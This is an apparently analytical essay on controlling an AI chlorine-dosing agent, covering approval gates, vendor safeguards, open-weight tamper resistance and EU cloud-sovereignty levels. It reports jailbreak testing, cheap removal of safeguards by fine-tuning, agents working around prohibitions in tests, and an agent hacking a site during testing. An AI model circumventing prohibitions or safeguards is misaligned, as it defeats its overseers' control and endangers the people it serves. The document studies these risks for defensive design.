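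Fail-closed behaviour has to hold for single requests and for the whole system. If the approval program does not answer the request about the 1.9, or sends an answer with an invalid signature, the dose stays as it was. The agent does not start if the approval program is unreachable, and it must stop acting if the program becomes unreachable later, so switching off the approval program also stops the agent.

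Finally, every approved action must leave a signed record that outsiders can check. The entry for the 1.9 mg/L dose would contain the request, the decision and the time. The operator signs the chain of entries with a private key that the approval program does not hold. A regulator can verify the signature with the matching public key, apply the utility's rules to the recorded request, and check whether the decision matches. An approval of 9 mg/L under a limit of 2.5 mg/L would show that the approval program had failed or that someone had taken it over. This requirement covers only approved actions, but the utility should also record refusals, because it needs to count them to know when to switch to the preset dose.

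### What the proof covers

Dobrin and Chmiel used proof-checking software on part of the fail-closed behaviour. They proved that, in an abstract model of their system, a gate configured to fail closed lets a request through only if there was an approval and no communication error. They also checked that the model allows a configuration without fail-closed behaviour, since otherwise the statement might be trivially true.

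They then proved properties of the code itself, specifically of a function in the "circuit breaker", which stops requests for a while after the approval program repeatedly fails to respond. The function has three inputs: the breaker's state (closed in normal operation, open after failures, or half-open while it tests for recovery), whether a waiting period has ended, and whether a trial request is already under way. These inputs give 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 cases. The proof shows that the function lets a request go ahead only in normal operation, after the waiting period, or as the single trial during recovery.

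Twelve cases are few enough to check by hand, and the developers also run an ordinary test of all twelve. This is a good argument for keeping safety components small, but it also means the proof covers little of the system. The developers tested the code that signs approvals, keeps the log and applies the rules, but did not prove it correct. The proof assumes that the breaker has correct information about whether the approval program is reachable, and they have not yet confirmed this under heavy load. The proof also cannot show that a plant has no second path to the pump, or that 2.5 is the right limit. The developers' own attack tests found no way through, but they have not yet commissioned an outside team to attack a live installation.

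### A permitted dose can still be wrong

A gate enforces only the rules it has. *Faramesh* (2026), which describes a control layer for agents, lists the correctness of the rules among the things it does not guarantee. According to *aiAuthZ* (2026), which describes a similar gateway, a series of permitted actions can add up to harm that no single action reveals. Suppose the town's water needs 1.9 mg/L of chlorine during a warm week and the agent proposes 1.0 mg/L for five days. All 135 doses pass the check, but the far end of the network may have almost no chlorine left.

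The rules can also be wrong. DWQR, Scotland's drinking water regulator, investigated a non-AI case at the Alligin treatment works in August 2024. Chlorine dosing had stopped, but the automatic shutdown did not trip at first. Someone had lowered its trigger levels to 0.01 and 0.05 mg/L during earlier maintenance, and nobody had reset them.

Better rules can close some of these gaps. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) argues for rules that account for the agent's earlier actions. The utility could require a daily average of at least 1.4 mg/L unless the outlet sensor shows enough chlorine. That rule would flag the warm-week error on the first day.

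Better rules are easier to write when the agent's actions are simple. If the agent submitted a program to run the pump indefinitely, the check would be much harder. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (2026) proves that any procedure that approves every program that never takes a forbidden action will also approve some that do. A checker can run a program and catch a violation when it happens, but the absence of violations so far doesn't rule out a later one. The problem becomes solvable if the rule covers only a fixed number of steps, though the check then takes about as long as running those steps. A single dose avoids this problem because the software only has to compare one number with two limits.

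The gate would also work better with more options than yes and no. *Kairos* (2026) explains that a monitor limited to those two must err towards either refusing legitimate work or letting attacks through, because an action's purpose is often unclear. The paper's design therefore holds some actions before they take effect. The utility could hold a large dose increase for a few minutes until a second sensor confirms the low reading. The delay is worthwhile because nobody can remove the chlorine once it is in the pipe.

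Lu and Bengio (2026), in *AI Safety*, propose a longer list of responses. Before an important action, the control layer can permit it, impose extra controls, ask for a revised plan, refer the decision to a person or trigger a safe fallback. It would rely partly on a separate AI model, trained to predict consequences without pursuing goals of its own. This model might predict that 1.0 mg/L is too little in a warm week, which a fixed cap cannot do. But its predictions would need testing like any other model's, and they would be hardest to test in rare conditions. Lu and Bengio therefore treat it as one layer alongside conventional software checks and independent verification.

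These additions only partly answer the objection, because the town still depends on the judgement of the model and the engineer within the permitted range.

### Advice leaves nothing to block

A system that only advises takes no action that a gate could block. Dobrin and Chmiel exclude text filtering from their design, and *Kairos* also leaves harm from an agent's written replies out of scope. Suppose the utility's model stops proposing doses to the software and only writes recommendations to the engineer. If it recommends 9 mg/L and she types that in, no approval program checks the dose.

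The controller's cap would still reject the dose, because the limit next to the pump applies to every dose, whoever proposed it. Limits outside the model can therefore still work when the AI advises a person instead of acting itself, if they are enforced close enough to the equipment. Sha gives the example of a patient who, after major surgery, may press a button to get more morphine from a pump. Nobody can verify the patient's decisions, so the pump system must be safe even when the patient acts unsafely. A person who follows an AI system's bad advice is in much the same position.

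This reply fails when the advice leads to no action. If the model's advice is that the reading of 0.4 mg/L is probably a sensor fault, and the engineer leaves the dose alone, the cap has nothing to reject. An independent low-chlorine alarm could still warn her. In a hospital, a doctor may follow AI advice that a patient needs no further tests, and there may be no instrument to detect a missed diagnosis. Architectural control offers little there, and safety depends mostly on the quality of the advice and on the doctor.

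### When refusing is dangerous

Refusal may not be safe in a plant that must keep running, though software engineers often treat it as the safe answer. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (1998), a since-replaced edition of part of IEC 61508, notes that some safe states exist only while the equipment is under continuous control. The standard also avoids the concept of "fail safe", which it describes as useful mainly for fairly simple systems with well-defined ways of failing.

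Protection and service can conflict in water treatment, even without AI. In November 2025, the Pembury works in England repeatedly shut down because its water was too cloudy to disinfect reliably. The Drinking Water Inspectorate (2026) found that the safeguards operated correctly and that no undisinfected water left the site during these shutdowns. But the shutdowns drained the reservoir, and the resulting loss of supply affected up to 60,170 consumers. The company then issued a boil-water notice so it could run the works outside the normal cloudiness limit. The Inspectorate blamed poor process control, monitoring and maintenance, which the safeguards could contain only while the stored water lasted.

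DWQR's *Loch Calder WTW Disinfection Failure* describes an incident in July 2021, when plastic debris jammed a valve on the only chlorine pump in service. Staff stopped the flow of water, but the reservoirs ran low, so they restarted it and added chlorine to the tanks by hand. In total, undisinfected water entered the supply for 3 hours and 22 minutes. The regulator concluded that an automatic switch to a standby pump would have prevented this.

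Restarting a plant can also be dangerous. At the Burncrooks works in October 2022, power dips caused two shutdowns in quick succession, and the restart was long and laborious. According to DWQR, water leaving the chlorine contact tank had no disinfection for around four hours. A control that often stops and restarts a plant could therefore cause the harm it was meant to prevent.

A gate cannot solve this alone. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) proves that a gate which only permits or refuses actions can enforce only rules that forbid something, and only if it can detect when the forbidden thing is about to happen. Such a gate can enforce "Never dose above 2.5" but not "Every low reading is eventually followed by enough chlorine," because it cannot supply a dose that the agent never proposed. Mechanisms that can also insert their own actions can enforce more rules. Simplex is one of these, since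 its simple controller takes over and keeps the plant running.

The utility therefore has to be able to refuse the agent's commands without stopping the plant, and to plan a safe state for each kind of failure. If the approval program breaks, the controller ignores the agent and applies its preset dose. Holding the last dose would be a poor choice because the outlet reading may have been low when the program failed. A preset of 2.0 mg/L would cover water that needs more chlorine, but it would waste some chlorine and lead to complaints about taste. If the pump fails, a standby pump takes over, and if both fail, the plant stops the water.

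Stopping the water is safe only for a limited time. If the reservoir holds 4,500 cubic metres and the town uses 9,000 a day, staff have about 12 hours to repair a pump. After that, they must choose between dry taps and water that people have to boil. They should plan for that choice in advance with the health authorities rather than leave it to code that refuses by default.

Dobrin and Chmiel acknowledge part of this problem. If an attacker overwhelms the approval program, their design turns a possible bypass into an outage. They describe the outage as real and leave the operator to manage it. That is often reasonable for office software, but at a water plant it leaves the operator with much of the safety engineering, and the four properties do not cover what the fallback should be.

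The fallback can also weaken as people come to rely on the AI system. If the utility keeps only 1,500 cubic metres in storage because the forecasts are good, the 12 hours shrink to four. If the AI runs the plant closer to its limits, the simple controller may have too little room to recover. The utility would have to recalculate its safe states whenever it saved money elsewhere because the agent was performing well.

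### Whoever holds the key

Someone must be able to change the limits, and that person can misuse the power. Nothing in Dobrin and Chmiel's design stops an operator who signs a malicious rule. Outsiders with the public key can detect the misuse afterwards, but the town may already have drunk the water. *Faramesh* also treats malicious human operators as out of scope, and describes this limitation as common to all authorisation systems.

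People with good intentions can also disable protections. At the Herricks works in September 2021, staff had blocked the automatic shutdown that would have accompanied a switch to an unreliable pump, to avoid nuisance alarms. When chlorine dosing failed at 2:45 a.m., the works kept running, according to DWQR. No AI system was involved, but an approval program would have accepted the same change from anyone authorized to make it.

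The usual remedy is to require approval from more than one person. Dobrin and Chmiel have a prototype in which several people must sign before the operator's key takes effect, but it is not ready for production. At the utility, the duty engineer and the water quality manager might both have to sign any change to the limits. At night, however, contamination may require more chlorine at once, and the manager may be asleep. The two could agree in advance on an emergency range of up to 3.5 mg/L. The engineer could activate it alone for 12 hours, and its use would be logged. A wired cut-off set just above that range would limit the dose regardless of what anyone signed, though staff with access to the equipment could still disconnect it.

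Dobrin and Chmiel consider it an advantage that the operator holds the key, because the operator bears the consequences of what the agent does in its plant. But the vendor then cannot correct the cap if a utility sets it at 25 instead of 2.5.

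## The case for relying on the vendor's alignment and safeguards

If a utility mistypes its dose cap as 25 mg/L, its best remaining protection may be a model that never proposes a dose that high. That depends on how the vendor trained the model. Training matters even when the cap is right, because a permitted dose can still be wrong. People who would rely mainly on the vendor argue that it knows the model best, sees attacks on all its customers, can correct a fault everywhere at once, and can train the model to judge situations that no rule covers.

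### What the vendor can see and fix

A utility that rents a model sees only its answers. The vendor has the weights, the training data and the results of earlier tests, so it can look for the cause of a bad answer and retrain the model, while the utility can only reject the answer. Some of this advantage, however, comes from keeping the weights secret. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that outside researchers can audit an open-weight model for flaws and check the developer's claims about it. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a safety organisation, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer of such models.

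The vendor's ability to monitor many customers at once is harder to replace. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that the most sophisticated misuse can involve many tasks spread over several sessions and accounts, so checking each interaction separately is not enough. Suppose a thief steals the logins of the utility and thirty other companies, then uses each account to request one harmless-looking piece of code for an attack on a pump controller. The utility would notice one odd request at most, while the vendor could connect all thirty-one.

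A vendor that hosts its own model can also replace a faulty version for every customer on the same day. With open weights, as Tse and colleagues note, a fix works only where downstream developers choose to adopt it. But if a hosted update makes more hazardous errors, it reaches every utility that rents the model just as quickly, including those that had thoroughly tested the old version. Central updates are most valuable when attackers are already exploiting a flaw and least welcome at a plant that wants to keep the version it has tested.

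### Judgement where the rules run out

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. In October 2026, OpenAI reorganised it around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. According to OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company made this change because, as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address, while staying faithful to human oversight.

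The chlorine agent could easily meet such a situation. Suppose the outlet sensor reads 0.4 mg/L, and the prompt includes a maintenance note that someone cleaned the sensor ten minutes ago. The utility has instructed the agent to raise the dose when chlorine is low, with no exception for a freshly cleaned sensor. A model that followed the instructions literally would propose 1.9 mg/L, which the cap would allow. One with better judgement would point out the cleaning and ask the engineer to test a sample by hand.

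The Spec also limits how far a model may act on its own judgement. In passages quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, OpenAI warns against a model privately deciding what someone "really" wants. The model should point out what the person may have overlooked and leave the decision to them. It should also support attempts to correct it or shut it down, and it should not get around a prohibition by delegating the work or acting indirectly. Agents in Li and colleagues' tests often found such workarounds.

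According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI sets the boundaries and trains models to respect them, developers direct their applications within those boundaries, and users direct the work within the limits set by both. If the utility rented an OpenAI model, it would be the developer and the engineer would be the user. Neither could remove a boundary that OpenAI had set. This would limit what an intruder could do with the model, but it would also prevent the utility from correcting a boundary that OpenAI had drawn badly.

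The Spec describes what OpenAI is aiming for, and the company acknowledges that its models do not yet fully reflect it. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* notes that the update followed an incident in which an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during testing. thezvi complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so teach little about hard cases. He also regrets that users can now override the section on controlling side effects, which previously had the Spec's highest level of authority.

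Good judgement is difficult for a safety engineer to rely on because it has no known failure rate. The utility could estimate one for a particular situation, for example by running 300 variations of the cleaned-sensor case. But judgement is attractive mainly because it might work in situations nobody thought of, and nobody can write test cases for those in advance.

### Anthropic's layers, from training to stored logs

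Vendor safeguards mostly address deliberate misuse, such as a stranger asking Anthropic's public model, Fable 5, for code to take over a water plant's controllers. Anthropic described its approach in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (June 2026), which it published when a government order forced it to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a restricted version of the same underlying model.

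The model's training should lead it to refuse. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes a team that writes usage policies, influences how the company trains its models, and enforces the policies while the models are in use.

Even if the model would comply with a request, a filter may still intervene. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the safeguards can block queries about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry and pass them to Opus 4.8, an older model. Anthropic said this happens in under 5% of sessions.

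Before the launch, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total trying to defeat these protections. None found a universal jailbreak, a method that unlocks a wide range of the model's hacking abilities. Narrower jailbreaks, which extract some information in specific circumstances, do exist.

Monitoring comes next, to detect successful attacks and shut them down quickly. It relies on stored data, so Anthropic required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days. If staff discover a new jailbreak, they can then search the past month for anyone who used it, instead of only watching for new attempts.

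The vendor's safeguards are meant to ensure that any successful attack is either narrow or requires a lot of resources. An attacker who gets one useful answer from a narrow jailbreak needs another jailbreak for the next step. Anthropic suspects that no vendor can currently achieve perfect resistance, and expects that someone will eventually find universal jailbreaks.

The arithmetic of testing supports that expectation. Suppose the testers had spent 3,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak. If discoveries came at random, this would show with 95% confidence that finding one takes at least 1,000 hours of work on average. A thousand attackers could do that much work in an hour, and Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. Functional safety figures for random failures, such as a worn relay in a pump, do not carry over to attackers, who can search for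 weak points and share what they find. A vendor therefore has good reason to keep monitoring after a successful round of tests.

Anthropic claimed that Fable's safeguards were the most effective yet deployed, but it had an interest in saying so, because it wrote the statement to argue that the government's order was unjustified. The involvement of outside testers makes the claim more credible. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* credits the two government testing bodies with materially improving its systems' security.

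### What a utility gives up by running the model itself

If the utility drops its American vendor and installs an open-weight model on its own servers, it gets the model's alignment with the weights, at least at first, but not the services around the model. *AI Goes Off the Grid* (2025), a review of how local AI affects governance, argues that both technical safeguards and regulation have relied on a central provider that can monitor and restrict use. The table applies this argument to the utility.

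| Function | Model hosted by the vendor | Model on the utility's servers |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The vendor can compare activity across accounts | The utility sees only its own use, and only if it keeps logs |
| Account bans | The vendor can cut off a thief who uses a stolen login | The utility can close the login, but anyone can download the same model elsewhere |
| Recall of a faulty version | The vendor withdraws it for everyone | The developer can publish a correction, but old copies keep working |
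| A single point for regulation | An authority can order one company to act | An authority has to reach each operator separately |

Recalling a released model can fail even when everyone involved tries to help. *AI Goes Off the Grid* gives the example of a model trained on posts from a hateful internet forum. Hugging Face took it down quickly, but people could still download it elsewhere.

Losing the vendor as a single point of regulation matters less for a water utility than for an anonymous user with a powerful laptop, because regulators already know where the utility is and can inspect it. The utility can also replace some of the vendor's services by keeping logs and adding its own filters, but it lacks the vendor's view across thousands of other customers and has to find out about newly discovered flaws by itself.

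Tse and colleagues warn of another risk from local training. Fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on new data, can weaken its safeguards even when the data are harmless. If a utility fine-tuned its model on ten years of dosing records, the model might propose better doses but also become more likely to follow a dangerous instruction. The utility should therefore repeat its safety tests after every round of training, including tests unrelated to chlorine.

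### How long safeguards last in open-weight models

Deliberately removing a model's safeguards takes little money or computing power. *AI Goes Off the Grid* reports that one group almost completely removed the safeguards from models with 70 billion parameters for under $200. Another group needed only 100 examples and an hour on one consumer graphics card to make a Llama 2 model comply with nearly all the unsafe prompts it had refused.

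Researchers have since tried to build safeguards that survive such training. Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026), in *A Few Steps Further*, reviewed fifteen of these defences and found two broad strategies. Some try to stop the model from learning harmful behaviour. Others let it learn this behaviour but try to ruin its general abilities in the process, so that the attacker ends up with a useless model.

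The researchers then tested six defences on four models with seven or eight billion parameters. They trained each defended model three times through a set of 9,000 harmful questions and answers, and repeated this at three learning rates, which set how much each training step changes the model. In all 72 runs, the model ended up more harmful than it was at release, by an average of 0.372 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one model at the highest learning rate, the defended versions' final harmfulness scores were within 0.013 of the undefended version's.

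One defence kept harmfulness low on one model throughout, and some attacks succeeded only by damaging the model's abilities. But the developer has to choose a defence before release, and the attacker can then look at the result and train for longer. Zloczower and colleagues conclude that current defences mostly delay harmful training and should not yet count as lasting protection.

A more hopeful approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) describes models whose developers filtered the training data to remove text on dual-use biology (biology that could also help someone make a weapon). The models kept their general abilities and resisted up to 10,000 steps of adversarial training on 300 million tokens (words and word fragments).

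*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) casts doubt on that result. It shows that changing how an unfiltered model's parameters are represented, which takes little compute, can reproduce the filtered model's apparent resistance. Slow relearning therefore doesn't prove that filtering caused the resistance, and the paper suggests that filtering may add little or none.

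The Chinese company Moonshot used this approach on a much larger model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, in October 2026. Before publishing the weights, it removed cyber-related material from the training data and reinforcement learning tasks, while keeping the model's general coding skills. According to The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, the model scored 81.0% on Moonshot's hacking test, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

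This protection stays with the weights wherever they are run, because the user has no filter to switch off. It may also be more useful than ineffective refusals. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that the earlier Kimi K3's safeguards did not block offensive hacking work when British and American government testers evaluated it. But a model that scores 81% is still a capable hacking tool, and K3.1 Pro outperformed its predecessor despite the filtering. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how much of the missing skill an attacker could restore with further training.

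The filtering also hinders defenders, because finding holes in their own software takes the same skill as finding them in someone else's. Moonshot itself argues that open-weight models can help organisations inspect older systems that get little attention. A waterworks with twenty-year-old control software might want that help.

This research concerns people who remove safeguards on purpose, which the utility has no reason to do. None of it measures whether a model proposes the right chlorine dose. An attacker with an altered open model may still target the utility's pumps, and renting a closed model does not protect against that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that attackers may be able to use open-weight models to find weaknesses in similar closed models, so the closed vendor's safeguards may also become less effective.

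### General safeguards in a particular plant

The most serious objection for a utility is that the vendor does not know the utility's plant. The vendor can teach a model that 9 mg/L is too much chlorine almost anywhere, but not that one district's old iron pipes use up chlorine every August. Tse and colleagues, who stress how much control developers lose when they release weights, also observe that closed vendors have only a limited view of how customers use their models. Safety evaluations have a similar gap because, as *AI Goes Off the Grid* notes, they typically examine a model's outputs in controlled tests rather than in real deployments.

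Vendors can reply that the customer should supply the local facts and the model should use them sensibly. The updated Model Spec has a new section on considering context carefully. Supplying context works for facts that someone has written down, so the utility should mention its iron pipes in the prompt, but it does not help with what an experienced engineer knows and has never recorded.

General safeguards can also block legitimate work. Many users complained that Fable's were too broad, as Anthropic acknowledged. The chlorine agent constantly writes about a toxic chemical, which could trigger a chemistry filter. If the filter sent 5% of the agent's 10,000 yearly proposals to an older model, 500 proposed doses a year would come from a model the utility might never have tested. The true figure could be far lower or higher, because Anthropic's estimate covers all kinds of users. The utility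 would need to record which model answered each prompt, and either test both models or reject proposals from the older one.

Vendors mainly address overblocking by offering a less restricted version to users they have vetted. Anthropic offered Mythos 5, with some of Fable's safeguards lifted, to the US government, approved biology researchers and partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for selected organisations. Forrester reported that broader access programmes would follow. Vetting lets a vendor keep strict filters for unvetted users without hampering the vetted ones. But the vendor decides who qualifies, and a utility serving 60,000 people is less likely to get its attention than a national government.

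### Confidential logs and commercial interests

The 30-day retention rule conflicted with confidentiality. According to Anthropic, it applied to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on every platform that offered them. Paid users of earlier models could opt out, an option that iTnews' *Anthropic releases Mythos-class model for public use* describes as a requirement for regulated industries. Hospitals have to protect patient records, and lawyers may lose the privilege that covers their clients' communications. The water utility's prompts contain alarm thresholds and extracts from its operating manual, which would help an attacker who broke into the vendor's storage.

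Anthropic responded in September 2026 with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards. Customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, encrypted with their own keys. Anthropic's automated systems scan a rolling window of this data for serious misuse and stolen logins. They send any warnings to the customer, and no Anthropic employee reviews them. OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, according to The Stack's *Anthropic's new Mythos and Fable models*.

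This answers much of the confidentiality objection, but it gives the customer more to do. A large bank has security staff who can investigate a warning overnight, while the small utility may have one engineer on duty, who is watching the pumps. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that the feedback behind the design came from a self-selected group of large buyers. The ability to link the parts of an attack spread over thirty-one companies was one of the strongest reasons for trusting the vendor with monitoring, and Anthropic's announcement does not explain how the system would do this when each company holds its own logs.

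The vendor's commercial interests are a further reason for caution. A vendor earns money when customers use its model, and strict safeguards drive some of them away. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) commits the company to optimising responses for users' benefit and not for revenue. Anthropic did impose the retention rule despite "real costs for us with customers". Three months later, after complaints from regulated industries, it offered them a way to keep their data. It kept the automated monitoring, so this looks more like a reasonable compromise than a retreat, but large customers clearly influenced a safety measure.

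A vendor also has a commercial reason to be careful, since poisoning a town would badly damage its business. That reason is strongest for failures that people would trace to the model, and weaker for a slightly wrong dose that nobody connects with it. The utility can test the doses itself, but it has no comparable way to find out whether the vendor cut its safety testing short to meet a launch date.

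## The case for sovereign or in-house control

The water utility cannot check how carefully its vendor tested the model or stop the vendor from replacing it next month, but the utility still has to answer to the town if the water makes people ill. Supporters of sovereign or in-house control argue that an institution responsible for an essential service should not depend on a model that a supplier, or a foreign government with power over that supplier, can change or withdraw.

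The argument applies even when the vendor is careful and well-meaning. A vendor may retire a model that no longer earns enough, tighten a filter because of misuse in another country, or obey its own government, as Anthropic did in June 2026. Each decision may be sensible, but the utility has no say in it. Matheson's *European Parliament Presents Draft Report On The Cloud And AI Development Act* (2026) quotes the Dutch MEP Reinier van Lanschot's warning that "someone else can switch it off".

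Changes to a vendor's model should worry a safety engineer as much as shutdowns do, because the utility's earlier test results no longer apply. After one year with two hazardous doses, the utility had to design for as many as six a year. If it ran the same version for five years and counted ten hazardous doses, that upper limit would fall to about 3.4 a year. If the vendor replaced the model every January, the count would restart each time and the utility would have to keep designing for six. An unchanged model keeps its faults, so a utility that controlled its own model would still need to update it sometimes, but it could choose the date and finish its tests first.

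### What a state wants, and what a hospital wants

Governments make this argument about whole economies. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a bill that would set EU-wide rules for cloud services, responds to Europe's dependence on a few suppliers. Three companies from outside the EU control over 70% of the European cloud market, and EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has not recovered. The Commission worries that foreign laws could compel access to data and that decisions made abroad could interrupt services in Europe. As British prime minister, Keir Starmer similarly argued in June 2026 that Britain must remain in control of the technology underpinning its economy, according to City AM's *Britain's first sovereign AI model secures blue-chip backing*. Unlike a hospital, a state can act on this argument by passing laws, directing public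 purchasing or paying for a model's training.

A hospital has narrower concerns. It wants to keep patient records where it can protect them, and it wants the tool that sorts its X-rays to work at all hours. A domestic supplier that went bankrupt would hurt it as much as a foreign one that closed the hospital's account. Unless its records are subject to foreign law, the hospital cares less about the supplier's nationality than about being able to run the tool itself.

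Banks answer to financial regulators for the services they rent as well as those they run. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires them to investigate the cloud companies they use. IT Brief UK reports that data sensitivity, resilience and governance requirements can limit how banks, healthcare organisations and public bodies use AI that foreign companies develop and host.

A small language community may benefit more from an open licence than from national ownership. Romansh, a language of eastern Switzerland, has only tens of thousands of speakers, so commercial vendors have little reason to serve them well. The speakers cannot pass laws or build a data centre. They mainly need a model that handles their language and a licence that lets them adapt it.

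These interests can conflict. If a government required every hospital to use one national AI service, the requirement would protect hospitals from a foreign order. But each hospital would then depend on a ministry that could also change or end the service, and doctors might lose a foreign tool they had good reason to prefer.

### Four degrees of local control

The water utility could keep its American vendor's model but have a domestic cloud company host it. American authorities could no longer demand the prompts from an American host, though they could still demand anything the vendor received. The vendor would still own the model and could end the host's licence.

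The utility could also install a vendor's model in its own building. Tech.eu's *Cosine secures industry backing for Britain's first sovereign frontier model* (2026) describes a platform from Cosine, a British AI company, that can run entirely within a customer's infrastructure. Nobody outside could then switch the model off by remote command, but the software might still stop when its licence expires or when it cannot contact the vendor. Before signing a contract, the utility could check for this by disconnecting a test server from the internet, setting its clock past the end of the licence, and seeing whether the model still answers.

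An open-weight model on the utility's own servers need not have such a switch. The utility's copy keeps working if the developer goes bankrupt, and the utility can retrain it. But developers often publish the weights without the training data, so the utility may not be able to find out what the model was trained on.

If a model is trained domestically, the country has a laboratory that can repair it and build the next version. But that laboratory, not the utility, controls the training, so a closed domestic model may leave the utility with less control than a foreign open-weight model that it runs itself.

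| Arrangement | What the operator can inspect | What it can change | Whether it can keep the model running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign model on a domestic cloud | The model's answers and the operator's own logs | Prompts and outside checks | Only while the vendor licenses the model and the host runs it |
| Vendor's model in the operator's facility | Also the network traffic, and each new version before use | Also the date of updates; retraining only if the contract allows it | Yes, if neither the licence nor the software depends on the vendor's continued consent |
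| Open-weight model on owned machines | Also the weights, but often not the training data | Also the weights themselves | Yes, while it has working machines and skilled staff |
| Domestically trained model | Whatever the laboratory publishes or shares | The weights if it has them, and perhaps the laboratory's plans | Only if it holds its own copy or the laboratory keeps the service going |

### The four assurance levels in the EU bill

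The Commission published its bill on 3 June 2026. It would sort cloud services for public bodies into four "Union assurance levels". These services include AI systems that a provider hosts and operates remotely, according to Wilson Sonsini's *European Commission Publishes Proposal for Act to Reduce Reliance on Foreign Cloud* (2026). The European Commission's *Annexes to the Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026) set out the criteria, and the table gives the main differences between the levels.

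| Level | Foreign control of the provider | Staff | Software | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Allowed | Support from outside the EU allowed, with safeguards | Must meet current cybersecurity standards | The provider assesses itself, and a national authority usually reviews the evidence |
| 2 | Allowed if the provider shows that foreign owners and governments cannot read customer data or disrupt the service | Must be in the EU | A full list of components, controls against remote disruption, and a plan for replacing foreign components | Independent auditors, then a national authority |
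| 3 | Forbidden, unless the Commission has approved the country | Must be EU citizens | As at level 2 | As at level 2 |
| 4 | Forbidden | Must be EU citizens | No foreign control over how the software develops | As at level 2, with a higher cybersecurity certificate |

Under all four levels, customer data generally stays in the EU. From level 2 upwards, nobody may use data from the service to train AI that a foreign company operates. Even at level 1, a provider under foreign control must guarantee that no law in its home country requires it to report software flaws to the authorities before anyone is known to have exploited them. A government that received such reports could use the flaws to break into systems before their owners knew the flaws existed.

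The utility's current arrangement might qualify for level 1 if its suppliers have companies established in the EU. Level 2 would be much harder to meet, because the provider would have to prevent a foreign government from reading customer data or interrupting the service, and it could not follow foreign sanctions that EU or national law does not recognise. Mondaq's *European Commission's Proposed Cloud Sovereignty Framework Creates New Compliance Tiers* quotes Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, as saying that the American CLOUD Act makes the stricter requirements "difficult to reach".

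Level 3 has an exception for providers from approved countries. To be approved, a country must protect personal data adequately, open its own market to EU cloud companies and have no measures that could force a provider to degrade or interrupt its service. A provider from an approved country would also have to pass tests on disruption and data access similar to those for foreign-controlled providers at level 2. The United States could hardly meet the condition on interruption while it can order an AI company to withdraw a model.

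Level 4 creates a conflict between national control and continuity of service. A provider must show that no foreign company holds effective control over the design, maintenance and evolution of its software. The annex covers software in general and has no separate rule for model weights. If auditors treated weights as software, a level 4 service might have to avoid an American or Chinese open-weight model whose developer still directs its evolution, even though nobody abroad could switch off the provider's copy. The same service could run on foreign chips, because the criteria don't cover hardware.

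None of the criteria concerns whether an AI system gives correct answers. The Commission explains that the AI Act protects health and safety but does not cover sovereignty, which the new bill addresses. A dosing agent on a level 4 service could still propose 9 mg/L, so the utility would need its cap as much as before.

### Whom the bill would bind, and when

National governments would have to identify which public activities help preserve public order in critical sectors, including drinking water, and assign each a level of 2, 3 or 4. Other public bodies would use level 1. Mondaq's *EU's Data Sovereignty Response to US AI Bans* reports that the Commission expects about 70% of public-sector workloads to fall at level 1 and only 1% of public services to need level 4. So the bill would exclude foreign suppliers from far less of the public sector than its strictest level suggests.

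If the water utility is a public body, the government would choose its level. If it is private, it could make a similar assessment voluntarily, though the Commission could later make assessments compulsory in highly critical sectors. A public buyer could also depart from the required level in exceptional cases, such as when no recognised service met its needs or compliance would be disproportionately expensive. The bill tells governments to consider whether using several vendors would be appropriate, but does not require it.

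The European Parliament's two lead negotiators, van Lanschot and the Spanish MEP Diego Solier, presented their proposed changes on 11 November 2026, which would make the assessment compulsory for private operators in highly critical sectors. According to techUK's *European Parliament CADA Draft Report Launched by Rapporteurs*, the requirements would apply to critical activities rather than whole companies. For example, the utility's dosing agent might need a level 3 service, while its billing chatbot could stay on its current service.

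Solier and van Lanschot also want one European list of activities and levels instead of separate national lists. They fear that providers would otherwise seek out the most lenient national authority. Critical health information would need level 3, and classified information level 4. Their other proposals include cutting the maximum time for leaving an unsuitable service from the Commission's 12 months to six.

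techUK, which represents British technology companies that could lose business under the bill, objects that the EU cannot supply enough domestic services to meet the resulting demand. The objection is self-interested but hard to dismiss, because the Commission itself proposed the bill partly on the ground that Europe lacks capacity. A short deadline could make a utility replace a service it has tested with one it has not.

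National governments are still negotiating. Their ministers took note of a progress report on 1 December 2026, according to TASR's *Ministerstvo*, and their draft leaves out defence and national security, which the two MEPs want to keep in. Matheson provisionally dates the committee vote to mid-March 2027 and the full Parliament's vote to April. Parliament and the governments must then agree on a text, with final adoption planned for late 2027.

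Under the Commission's version, governments would have a year after the law entered into force to make their first assessments, and operators would then have up to another year to move. The utility could therefore keep its current arrangement until about the end of 2029, even if the government decided that it needed a higher level.

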